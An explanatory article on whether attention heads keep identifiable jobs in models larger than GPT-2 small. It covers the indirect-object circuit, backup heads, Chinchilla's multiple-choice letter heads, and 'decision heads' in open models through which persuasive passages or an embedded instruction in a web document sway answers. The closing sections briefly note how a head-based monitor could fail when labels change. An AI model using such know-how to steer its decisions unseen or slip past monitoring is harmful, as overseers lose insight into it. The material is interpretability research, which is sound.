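# Whether attention heads keep identifiable jobs in language models larger than GPT-2 small

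## Assigning a job to an attention head, and the example of GPT-2 small

Today's large language models are built on a type of neural network called a transformer. An attention head is a unit in a transformer that moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Even a small model has more than a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computations a trained network performs, have assigned jobs to many heads, such as copying a name or detecting that a word has occurred before. The best-known assignments are for GPT-2 small, a model of about 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, and many models now in use are hundreds of times larger.

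Head-level localization is the claim that one or a few identifiable attention heads do a particular job in a model's computation. If this is true of large models, an auditor could in principle find the heads responsible for a behaviour, then monitor them or switch them off. Otherwise, the jobs assigned to heads in GPT-2 small describe only that model.

### How a transformer predicts a token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

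The model keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all) and one MLP block. The MLP block transforms each position's vector separately, so only the heads move information between positions. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the vector at the final "to" starts with no information about Mary, so some head has to bring it there.

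Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the account of heads that most later work uses. A head has two halves. The QK circuit decides which positions the head attends to: it compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to and including it, and softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The OV circuit decides what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes the result into the stream. With $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

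$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The query and key matrices enter only through $A$. A job description therefore has two parts, where the head attends and what it writes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The architecture gives some reason to expect heads to have separate jobs. Each head reads and writes through a narrow channel, which in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, compared with 768 in the residual stream. Nothing forces two heads to write to disjoint subspaces, but Elhage and colleagues point out that they can easily do so and never interact.

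### A head's contribution to the logits

After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The final vector is a sum: the original encoding, plus the output of every head, plus the output of every MLP block. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so the logits split into one term per component. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, write the term for a component with output $h$ as

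$$\Delta = \frac{1}{RMS}\, W_U\, h$$

where $RMS$ is the root mean square of the final vector on that prompt. (GPT-2 small uses a close relative of this rescaling, layer norm, which also subtracts the mean.) The entry of $\Delta$ for "Mary" is the amount by which the head pushes "Mary" up or down.

The split is exact only if the normalising factor is held fixed, and changing one head's output changes that factor slightly. Lieberum and colleagues found that this change is generally small, but they warn that the approximation may fail for components in the last few layers, which supply most of the final vector. Softmax ignores any constant added to all logits, so a head's raw contribution to a single logit means little by itself. Researchers therefore usually report a logit difference, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

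### Removing a head and swapping its output

To learn what a head causes, an experimenter has to intervene on it, because its contribution to the logits only describes how the output adds up. Ablation does this by replacing a component's output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resampling ablation uses its output on another prompt, typically one with a different right answer.

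In an invented model, the logit for "Mary" is 3.0 higher than the logit for "John". Head A contributes 2.0 of that gap because it raises the logit of every name by 3 and that of the name it attends to, here Mary, by 2 more. Head B, in a later layer, contributes 0.5, and the rest of the model contributes the remaining 0.5.

- Zero ablation of A takes 5 from "Mary" and 3 from "John". The gap shrinks by 2.0, and names as a class also lose their lead over words like "the".
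- Mean ablation over prompts with many other names leaves about 3 on every name. The gap again shrinks by about 2.0, but names keep their lead.
- Resampling from a prompt whose answer is "John" gives 3 to "Mary" and 5 to "John". The gap shrinks by 4.0.

All of these figures treat head B's contribution as fixed. In a real run, B reads the stream after A has written to it. Suppose that B's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.7 when mean ablation removes A's. The gap is then 2.2, so the total effect of the ablation, which includes changes in later components, is only 0.8. The direct effect, A's own contribution to the logits, is still 2.0. Whether A counts as "the head that supplies the name" depends a good deal on which of these two effects one reports.

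Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another, so resampling ablation is one form of it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still produces it. A head can therefore produce the behaviour on every ordinary run and still test as unnecessary.

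Path patching swaps activations only along the route from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver. The experimenter runs an original prompt and a second prompt, storing every head's output on each, then reruns the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. This rerun gives the new input to the receiver, which may be a later head's query or the logits. In a final run, the experimenter inserts that input and measures the change. The method can distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that affects it only through other heads.

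*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared metrics and corruption methods on models of up to six billion parameters and found that these choices could lead to different interpretability results.

### The indirect-object circuit

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing the sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it because it makes linguistic sense and a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small assigned a higher logit to the right name than to the other name on 99.3% of the prompts, and the average difference was 3.56.

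The explanation is a circuit, a small set of components and the connections between them, said to produce the behaviour. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The table follows the order of the computation on the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | "and", just after the first "John" | first "John" | copies John's identity one position along |
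| Duplicate Token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "and", just after the first "John" | produces the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the Name Movers' attention away from John |
| Name Mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
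| Negative Name Mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | final "to" | varies by head | supplies the name if the Name Movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found these classes by working backwards from the logits. They patched the path from each head to the logits, using replacement outputs from prompts containing three unrelated names, and this identified a few late heads. Three of them, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the number before the point is the layer), pushed strongly towards the right name and put an average attention weight of 0.59 on it. To check separately what the heads write, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix and on to the logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The Negative Name Movers passed the same test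 with the sign reversed. Both classes attend to Mary but have opposite effects, which illustrates why attention alone is poor evidence of function.

The next step back asked what makes the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John. Patching the routes into their queries turned up the four S-Inhibition heads. Their output holds two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in outputs from prompts in which one signal was intact and the other scrambled or inverted. The resulting logit difference was close to

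$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 when the name is random. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. A further step back, through the values of the S-Inhibition heads, led to the Duplicate Token and Induction heads as the origin of the position signal.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In the example, that would be "and", which is a useless prediction. In this circuit, the Induction heads' output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John". Two of the four also behaved as standard induction heads on repeated random tokens, so their general description was correct, but it was not enough to predict their role in IOI.

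#### Tests of the circuit

The researchers then tested the circuit as a whole on three criteria. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps when everything outside it is ablated. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Minimality requires that removing each head make some difference, given a suitable choice of other heads to remove, and every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness, the most demanding criterion, requires that the circuit and the full model degrade similarly when the same heads are removed from both. They did for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. However, a greedy search found subsets for which the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original difference, which shows that the circuit leaves out some components the model can use for this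 task.

Faithfulness was also a weak test. A reduced circuit without the Backup and Negative heads, and with fewer Induction and Duplicate Token heads, came within 0.1 logits of the full model, closer than the 26-head version's 0.46. A successful prediction on new prompts is better evidence that the account captures something real. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred "John", the wrong answer, from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

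The study left every MLP block running. Ablating all but the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads do not do the task alone.

#### The backup heads

The result most relevant to larger models came when Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads that do the same job. They expected the model to fail the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their output and made up most of the loss, and one of the Negative Name Movers even switched to supporting the right answer. The eight Backup Name Movers are the strongest compensating heads that don't belong to another class, selected with a 2% threshold that the researchers call arbitrary. On ordinary runs, four of them resemble the Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two favour John. Wang and colleagues guessed that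 dropout, the random disabling of units during training, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this. Later work calls such compensation self-repair.

#### Later checks on the same model

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for connections between heads without running prompts. They measured how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace a later head reads from. The strongest overlaps included links that the circuit predicts, such as S-Inhibition head 8.10 into the query of Name Mover 9.6, and Previous Token heads into the keys of Induction heads. The links through values, which carry the position signal in the circuit, were not among the top 20 scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues also rescored the Duplicate Token heads and replaced head 0.10 with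 head 0.5, which had the highest score.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last token. They copied the outputs of a candidate set from a prompt with a different repeated name, and counted a success when the model switched to that prompt's answer. In GPT-2 small, none of the 144 heads reached a 90% success rate alone or in a pair, but a set of three did. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in random seed, each needed two heads. The number varied more across ten training runs of Pythia-160m, another model with 12 layers of 12 heads. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set that the search found had five heads. All ten runs solved the task with 91 to 99%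 accuracy. The number of heads behind a behaviour can therefore vary even between models with the same size and design and similar accuracy.

### Direct localization, complex localization and integrated systems

Philosophers have studied how biologists assign functions to parts. In *Discovering Complexity* (2010, first published in 1993), Bechtel and Richardson describe two linked strategies. Decomposition divides a system's activity into component tasks, and localization finds the parts that carry them out. In *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997), Bechtel describes three kinds of model that researchers commonly move through. The first, direct localization, attributes a whole capacity to one part, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he assigned articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. The second, complex localization, gives several parts distinct subtasks, as Carl Wernicke did for language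 in 1874. In the third, an integrated system, the parts still do different things, but feedback lets each modulate the others, so no part's contribution can be fully understood alone. Bechtel's example is the macaque visual system, which has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections between them.

The claim "Head 9.9 supplies the name" is, taken alone, a direct localization. According to Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, a successful claim of this kind identifies what produces an effect but leaves open how. The 26-head circuit is a complex localization, and it also explains how the effect is produced, through subtasks with a traceable signal between them. On Ylikoski's account, the parts of a complex localization can serve more than one function, but their operations must be intelligible in isolation, and interactions within a part must matter more to its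 behaviour than interactions between parts.

The backup heads make that last condition harder to meet. What they write depends on whether the Name Movers are present, so a description of either class alone is incomplete. As in integrated systems, interaction shapes what each part contributes, but a transformer has no feedback within a single pass, since influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones.

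Researchers disagree about how much the parts of a system can interact before localization fails. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localization and decomposition. *Getting over Atomism* replies to such arguments that context-sensitivity and dynamic interaction among parts do not by themselves show that functional decomposition has failed. The reply seems right for attention heads. An induction head whose output serves as a pointer in one task and as a prediction in another still performs an operation we can state. The objection would apply if heads had no stable operation to state, and whether that happens in large models is an empirical question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that attention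 heads, like neurons, often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles.

### What surviving in a larger model could mean

A claim about what attention heads do can meet some criteria and fail others. The most familiar criteria are causal. A set of heads is necessary if removing it breaks the task, sufficient if it performs the task alone, and specific if removing it spares other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure necessity and specificity. They count a circuit as necessary only to the extent that removing it reduces accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types, because any large removal does damage. For specificity, they take the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit and subtract the average loss when they ablate other tasks' circuits. A result near zero means that ablating the task's own circuit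 does about as much damage as ablating another task's.

GPT-2 small does not set a high standard for larger models. Its three Name Movers are not necessary as a group, given the 5% loss. Three heads are sufficient to switch the answer in the test by He and colleagues, but that test leaves the rest of the model intact, so it is much weaker than requiring the heads to perform the task alone. Specificity looks doubtful because most of the Name Mover, Negative and Backup heads also affect next-token prediction on repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no indirect objects. Failing the strict versions of these tests would therefore not make a large model messier than GPT-2 small.

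A description of a head's job should also hold over all inputs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) treats the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, since an explanation that is accurate on one dataset may not transfer to another. For example, head 0.10 looks like a loose detector of repeated words on the IOI prompts. On ordinary web text, it attends strongly to the current token and, if that token is a repeated name, to an earlier occurrence of it. The IOI prompts use fifteen sentence templates, which could not have revealed this pattern.

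The additional heads in a larger model could each do a more specialised job, duplicate the same job, or share one job so thinly that it can't be identified in any single head. Counting the relevant heads does not distinguish these cases, and if several heads do the same job, ablating them one at a time can make it look as if none of them matters. Differences between training runs also complicate comparisons across sizes. Pythia-160m needed between one and five heads for the same task, depending on the training seed, so a similar difference between one small model and one large model may reflect the training run rather than the size.

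## Multiple-choice letters in Chinchilla 70B and later models

The indirect-object circuit was found in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same tools on Chinchilla 70B, which has 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64) and about 600 times as many parameters. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular which heads produce the letter of the chosen option.

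### Choosing an option and producing its letter

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 four-option questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. To answer one, a model has to choose an option and then output its letter. Lieberum and colleagues separated these two abilities by scoring three Chinchilla models twice, once on the letter each model ranked highest and once on the option text it ranked highest. Each prompt included five solved examples. Random guessing would score 25%.

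| Model | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model beat chance when scored on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge, but it could not turn that knowledge into the correct letter. A second test required no knowledge because the model only had to pick the option that repeated a given word. Again, only the 70B model beat chance. The two smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they did limit their answers to the valid letters.

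Much smaller models have since learned this skill, so it does not require 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues thought it appeared late in the Chinchilla family because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text.

The study focused on how Chinchilla chooses the answer's letter rather than how it retrieves the knowledge. It used questions from six MMLU topics on which the 70B model does well, and the prompts contained no solved examples. Each prompt ended in "Answer: (", so the next token had to be a bare letter. The example used below is an invented question in this format: "Which planet is the largest? (A) Mars (B) Venus (C) Jupiter (D) Earth".

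### The 45 components that push the right letter

With two candidate names, a researcher can measure a head by the logit difference between them. Four candidate letters need a different measure. Lieberum and colleagues took each component's direct contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D and subtracted the average of the four. For a letter $X$,

$$\Delta_{net}(X) = \Delta(X) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{Y \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Delta(Y)$$

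Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of C and 1 to the logits of A, B and D. The average across the four letters is 1.5, so the head's net direct effect on C is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A head that adds 2 to all four letters has a net effect of zero, even though it helps the model answer with a letter rather than another word. The measure therefore misses components that promote letters as a class. The researchers found several of these while exploring the model and left them out.

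When net effects on the correct letter were averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had fairly large effects and many had small ones. The top 45 components, made up of 32 attention heads (0.6% of all heads) and 13 MLP blocks, accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect. That 80% is a share of direct contributions, not of accuracy, and the sum excludes components that have a consistently negative effect on the correct letter.

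To test whether these 45 components control the answer, the researchers ran the model on one prompt and replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on a second prompt, usually one with a different correct letter. The patched model recovered most of the accuracy and loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter) when scored against the second prompt's answer. As with the three-head test in GPT-2 small, this shows that the components can switch the answer, but not that they could produce one alone.

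Most of the 13 MLP blocks strongly promoted one or two letters when those were correct, but had little effect or even did some harm when the answer was another letter.

### Four classes of head

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads by where they attend from the final position. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position, because a position with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output even when the head attends to it.

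| Class | Attends mainly to | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-letter | the letter of the right option | copies that letter to the output |
| Single-letter | one fixed letter, whatever the answer | unclear alone |
| Uniform | all four letters about equally | unclear alone |
| Amplification | the last few tokens of the prompt | may strengthen a signal already present |

The boundaries between the classes are not sharp, and a few heads fit none of them. Only the correct-letter heads look like part of a general method for answering. A single-letter head behaves in much the same way whichever option is right, and the letter it attends to usually can't help. The model computes the vector at "(A)" before it has processed any of the options, so that vector cannot contain a verdict on them. (The vector at "(D)" is an exception, because the first three options precede it.)

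Several single-letter heads might still do the job together. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this as a possible case of attention superposition, the hypothesis that one job is spread over several heads, so that no single head shows it clearly, but they did not test it. If they are right, the heads with readable jobs are only part of the mechanism, and the description of the circuit is too simple.

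### One question through the circuit

One might expect the model to copy each letter forward onto its option, so that a head could attend to "Jupiter" and pick up "C" there. An induction head works in a similar way. But the heads with large direct effects attend to the letters themselves, which come before the option texts. On the account that Lieberum and colleagues give, the planet question goes through these steps:

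1. Content-gatherer heads attend from the final position to the last token of "Jupiter" and write information about that option into the residual stream. The main ones are L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20 (L24 H18 is head 18 in layer 24).
2. Three further heads, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt. They may clean up or strengthen what the content gatherers wrote.
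3. Correct-letter heads use this information in their queries and attend to "C". Their OV circuits copy the letter to the output. L40 H62, one of these heads, has the largest direct effect of any component.
4. Amplification heads in later layers probably raise the logit of "C" further.

The evidence for the link between the first and third steps comes from path patching from each component at the final position to the correct-letter heads' queries. L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent effect on those heads' attention. It affects the answer mostly by influencing where other heads attend, which explains why its direct effect was small but its total effect was very large in the earlier measurements.

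The other input to the correct-letter heads is much less localized. These heads can copy "C" only if the vector at the position they attend to encodes the letter in a form their OV circuits can read. Many MLP blocks build up that encoding, mostly after layer 15, and different correct-letter heads depend on different blocks.

Lieberum and colleagues also do not establish how a content gatherer finds "Jupiter". They speculate that its query may hold a compressed version of the question, which matches the text of the right option. They did not validate every link in their diagram.

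### What the correct-letter heads match

A head that attends to "C" when C is right could be detecting the third item in a list, the letter C itself, or some mark of correctness. The researchers spent much of the study trying to distinguish these possibilities, which few people had attempted in earlier circuit analyses.

They collected the queries at the final position, and the keys at the four letters, from 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into its average ($\bar{q}$ or $\bar{k}$) and the deviation from that average on a particular prompt ($q'$ or $k'$). The match between a query and a key then has four parts:

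$$q \cdot k = \bar{q} \cdot \bar{k} + q' \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot k' + q' \cdot k'$$

The first two parts are the same for all four letters, so they cannot favour one of them. The third would favour the right letter if its key carried a general mark of correctness that a fixed query could detect. But only the fourth part separated the right letter from the others. So the letter's own vector does not mark it as correct, and the choice reaches these heads through the query.

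The researchers next found that the three directions in which the queries and keys vary most captured 65 to 80% of the variance. Patching in attention recomputed from these directions alone had the same effect as using the full vectors. The keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each letter. The queries pointed towards the corner for the right answer but were more scattered, perhaps because the model's predictions were sometimes uncertain. Four points always fit in three dimensions, so a head that only has to tell four letters apart needs no more than three. The result shows that the heads use little information outside these directions on these prompts, but it doesn't show what the four corners represent.

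To find out, the researchers changed the prompts and repeated the patching:

- Replacing the line breaks with other separators, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three-dimensional attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla did poorly at the task, and the correct-letter heads seemed not to contribute. An informal check found that they paid almost no attention to the numbers, although the information to copy appeared intact.

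Absolute position in the text is an unlikely explanation, because patching still worked between paired prompts of different lengths. The geometry suggests a mixture of the other two. For a random letter in second place, the query and key pointed in roughly the same direction as for "B" but were shorter, so the match was weaker. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use something like "Nth item in a list" together with something specific to A, B, C and D. They also suggest, more simply, that the list feature may be general but work best on the sequence the model saw most often in training.

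They then tried to write the head's operation as a few lines of code, with names such as "item numbers" for the keys, but the names were right only as a first approximation. Such code would not predict how the head behaves on options labelled 1, 2, C and D. This matters to an auditor because a monitor built on the simple description could fail if someone changed the labels.

### Where the measurements disagree

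Lieberum and colleagues patched each of the 45 components separately and found that their total effects on the answer tracked their direct effects "only somewhat". These effects should be about equal if the components do what their direct effects suggest, but the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, though later components might reduce logits that are too strong, or mixing activations from two prompts might distort the result.

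The effects also varied widely between prompts. Some heads had a median total effect of zero but still mattered on particular prompts. When B was the right answer, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, so patching in a component from such a prompt tended to push the model away from B. Because of these results, the researchers dropped their plan to use total effects to remove false positives from their list.

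The researchers suspected backup behaviour like that of the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small, and later work measured such compensation in Chinchilla 7B. If that is the cause, patching single heads underestimates how much they contribute on ordinary runs. But backup behaviour would not obviously explain why B differs from the other letters.

The patching tests sufficiency, so it does not find every component that takes part. The study also gives no evidence about what these heads do on ordinary text. However, largely the same heads reappeared on the word-matching questions, so the classification holds for more than the six MMLU topics.

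### The same stages in Olmo, Llama and Qwen

Chinchilla's weights are not public, so outside researchers could not check these heads directly, but they could look for similar heads in open models. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the comparison easier by describing multiple-choice answering in two stages, in which a model first selects an answer and later binds it to a symbol. In Chinchilla, the content gatherers belong to the first stage and the correct-letter heads to the second.

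In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied three instruction-tuned models: Olmo 0724 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers of 12 heads. They used 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. They also wrote questions that supply their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All three models could produce the colour word every time, so any error in the multiple-choice version must come from handling the options and letters.

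In their main experiment, the researchers moved the correct option, for example from A to B, and copied the state at the final position from one version of the question into the other. In Olmo, the answer switched decisively at layer 24. Replacing that layer's attention output switched the answer, and when the researchers patched the heads separately, a single head was responsible. Layers 22 and 23 had small effects.

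After layer 24, other heads made the letter visible in the output. The attention blocks in layers 26, 27 and 29 raised the chosen letter above the other three, whereas the MLP blocks mostly raised all four together. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contributed noticeably to any of the letters. Some of these heads favoured particular letters and so resembled the single-letter heads in Chinchilla. The pattern in Qwen was similarly sparse.

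Wiegreffe and colleagues measured these heads' outputs but not their attention patterns, so their results do not show whether the layer 24 head is a content gatherer or a correct-letter head. It more closely resembles L24 H18 in Chinchilla, because it has a large causal effect before the answer is readable as a letter.

Unusual labels separate the two stages more clearly. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C or D, although none of these was in the prompt. They then switched abruptly to the right symbols, Olmo in layer 29 and Qwen in layer 23. In another experiment, the researchers kept the right option in place but changed the labels from letters to numbers, and the key layer in Olmo was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position in the list and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.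 That would fit the "Nth item" part of the Chinchilla account, although the correct-letter heads seemed to mix position and symbol rather than separate them by layer.

The study also shows that the skill depends on training as well as size. The base version of Olmo 7B trained for about 652,000 steps, and its accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000. An earlier snapshot would have looked like Chinchilla 7B, despite having the same number of heads as the finished Olmo model.

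### Heads that attend to the end of an option

Chinchilla's content gatherers received only a preliminary analysis, but their counterparts in open models have become the better-studied part of the circuit. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, searched for them in 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. For each head they calculated how well the query at the final position matches the key at the line break after each option:

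$$S(i) = q_{last} \cdot k_{t_i}$$

where $t_i$ is the position of the line break after option $i$. They call this the QK-score, and they compute it before the model adds information about relative position. The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer. For each benchmark they chose the most accurate head on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

Without solved examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 38.8% of HellaSwag questions correctly, while its best head got 63.4%. With one solved example, the model rose to 60.7% and the head only to 64.1%. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the model's difficulty in turning a selection into a letter, which one example reduced. The comparison slightly overstates the head's advantage, because the researchers used labelled questions to choose it from about a thousand candidates. The best head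 also did not always beat the model. On MMLU, Llama 3 70B scored 75.3% and its best head 74.5%.

Four heads in Llama 3.1 8B (L16 H19, L17 H26, L17 H29 and L18 H9) beat the model's own output on all four benchmarks in the study. The answer could also be read from many other heads. On a simple word-matching test in English, even the thirtieth-best head was 98.5% accurate, while the tenth-best head in Llama 2 7B, a slightly smaller and older model, reached only 81.5%. A newer model of almost the same size can have many more heads that reveal the answer, and comparing models by parameter count alone would miss this.

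A score computed from a head's queries and keys shows where the head would attend, but not whether its output affects the answer. Tulchinskii and colleagues used such scores to find dozens of accurate heads, while Wiegreffe and colleagues used patching and found a single head in Olmo's layer 24. These results are compatible if many heads match the right option but only a few produce output that later layers use.

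The heads also differ in how much they depend on labels. When the symbols changed, the four best heads in Llama 2 7B became less accurate, while the four best in Llama 3 8B were much more stable. Tulchinskii and colleagues nevertheless describe the general class as unaffected by the choice of symbols. Whether a head attends to line breaks or letters can also depend on the prompt. With no solved examples in the prompt, scores at the letters were almost useless, but with five, some heads became accurate there.

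#### Decision heads and persuasion

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger causal test. The researchers gave four models factual questions that the models could answer, then added a passage arguing for a wrong option. When the passage changed a model's answer, they reran the persuaded prompt, replacing one head's output with that head's output on a neutral version of the prompt. They repeated this for every head and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

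In three of the four models, one head had a far larger effect than any other. In the fourth, two heads accounted for most of the effect. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads. They later tested the same heads on BBQ, a benchmark of paired questions, one with too little information to answer and one with enough. They copied a head's output from the informative prompt into the ambiguous one and counted how often the model switched from "cannot be determined" to the answer the evidence supports.

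| Model | Decision head | Gain in probability of the right answer | Gain for the next-best other head | Rank on BBQ | Answers switched on BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L17 H24 | 47.3 points | 12.0 points | 1st of 1,024 | 44.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | L29 H11 | 65.7 points | 12.5 points | 1st of 768 | 47.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18 H19 | 36.4 points | 11.4 points | 2nd of 1,024 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24 H31 | 36.1 points | 21.9 points | 3rd of 1,152 | 1.4% |
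| Qwen3 4B | L24 H29 | 28.4 points | 21.9 points | 1st of 1,152 | 6.0% |

Changing the answer is correct on BBQ, so the heads seem to select options in general, and persuasion seems to work through that mechanism. The Qwen heads still moved the logits substantially towards the supported answer on BBQ, but rarely far enough to change the model's choice. On the persuasion task, patching both heads raised the probability of the right answer by about 80 percentage points, so studying either head alone would have understated their combined effect.

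Sun and colleagues' figures cover only questions that all four models answered correctly without persuasion, and only passages that clearly switched the answer to the intended wrong one. For Llama 3 8B, this left 277 of 1,179 question-and-passage pairs. The ranking of heads could also change with the task. In Gemma, L28 H6 overtook L29 H11 when the model chose among web documents, one of which contained an instruction to select it.

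Decision heads attend from the final position to the line break after an option and copy an option's identity from there. Replacing only the attention pattern of L17 H24, and not the vectors it copies, recovered 42.1 of the 47.3 points, so the head's effect comes mainly from where it attends. Sun and colleagues consider decision heads closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads, because correct-letter heads attend to the letters.

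L17 H24 appears in both lines of work. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is among the top 1% of heads by QK-score on all four benchmarks that Tulchinskii and colleagues used. The match is not exact, because they studied a base model from a later release than the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B that Sun and colleagues patched. But the models are closely related, and the two methods that identified this position have little in common, since one reads queries and keys while the other replaces outputs.

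### Whether an option carries a mark of correctness

The Chinchilla work left open how a content gatherer attends to the right option. One proposal is that the model computes a "correct answer" feature, a direction in the residual stream whose value at the end of each option reflects how good that option is. The head would then only need to attend to the option with the highest value.

Sun and colleagues present evidence for something like this. They approximated the match between L17 H24's query and each option's key as a product of three numbers: one from the query, one fixed by the head's weights, and one from the option. On a given prompt, the first two are the same for every option, so the third determines which option matches best. When the researchers increased this third number in the key at one option's final token, the model chose that option more often. Adding random vectors had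 a negligible effect. They also traced changes in the number to heads in earlier layers that attend to keywords in the persuasive passage.

A feature like this cannot be the whole explanation, because information in a transformer moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the options come before the planet question, the vector after "Jupiter" cannot encode that Jupiter is right, because it is computed without the question. The same problem arises in the usual order when the answer depends on later options. If the question is which of four numbers is the largest, the vector after the first number cannot encode whether that number is the answer.

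An informal analysis posted on a web forum tested the first of these cases in three Llama 3 models, two with 3 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. On grade-school science questions, the 70B model was 98.6% accurate with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In each model, nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects in both formats. Some of these heads attended to the line break after the right option and others to its letter, so both of Chinchilla's main attention patterns also appear in an unrelated model of the same size.

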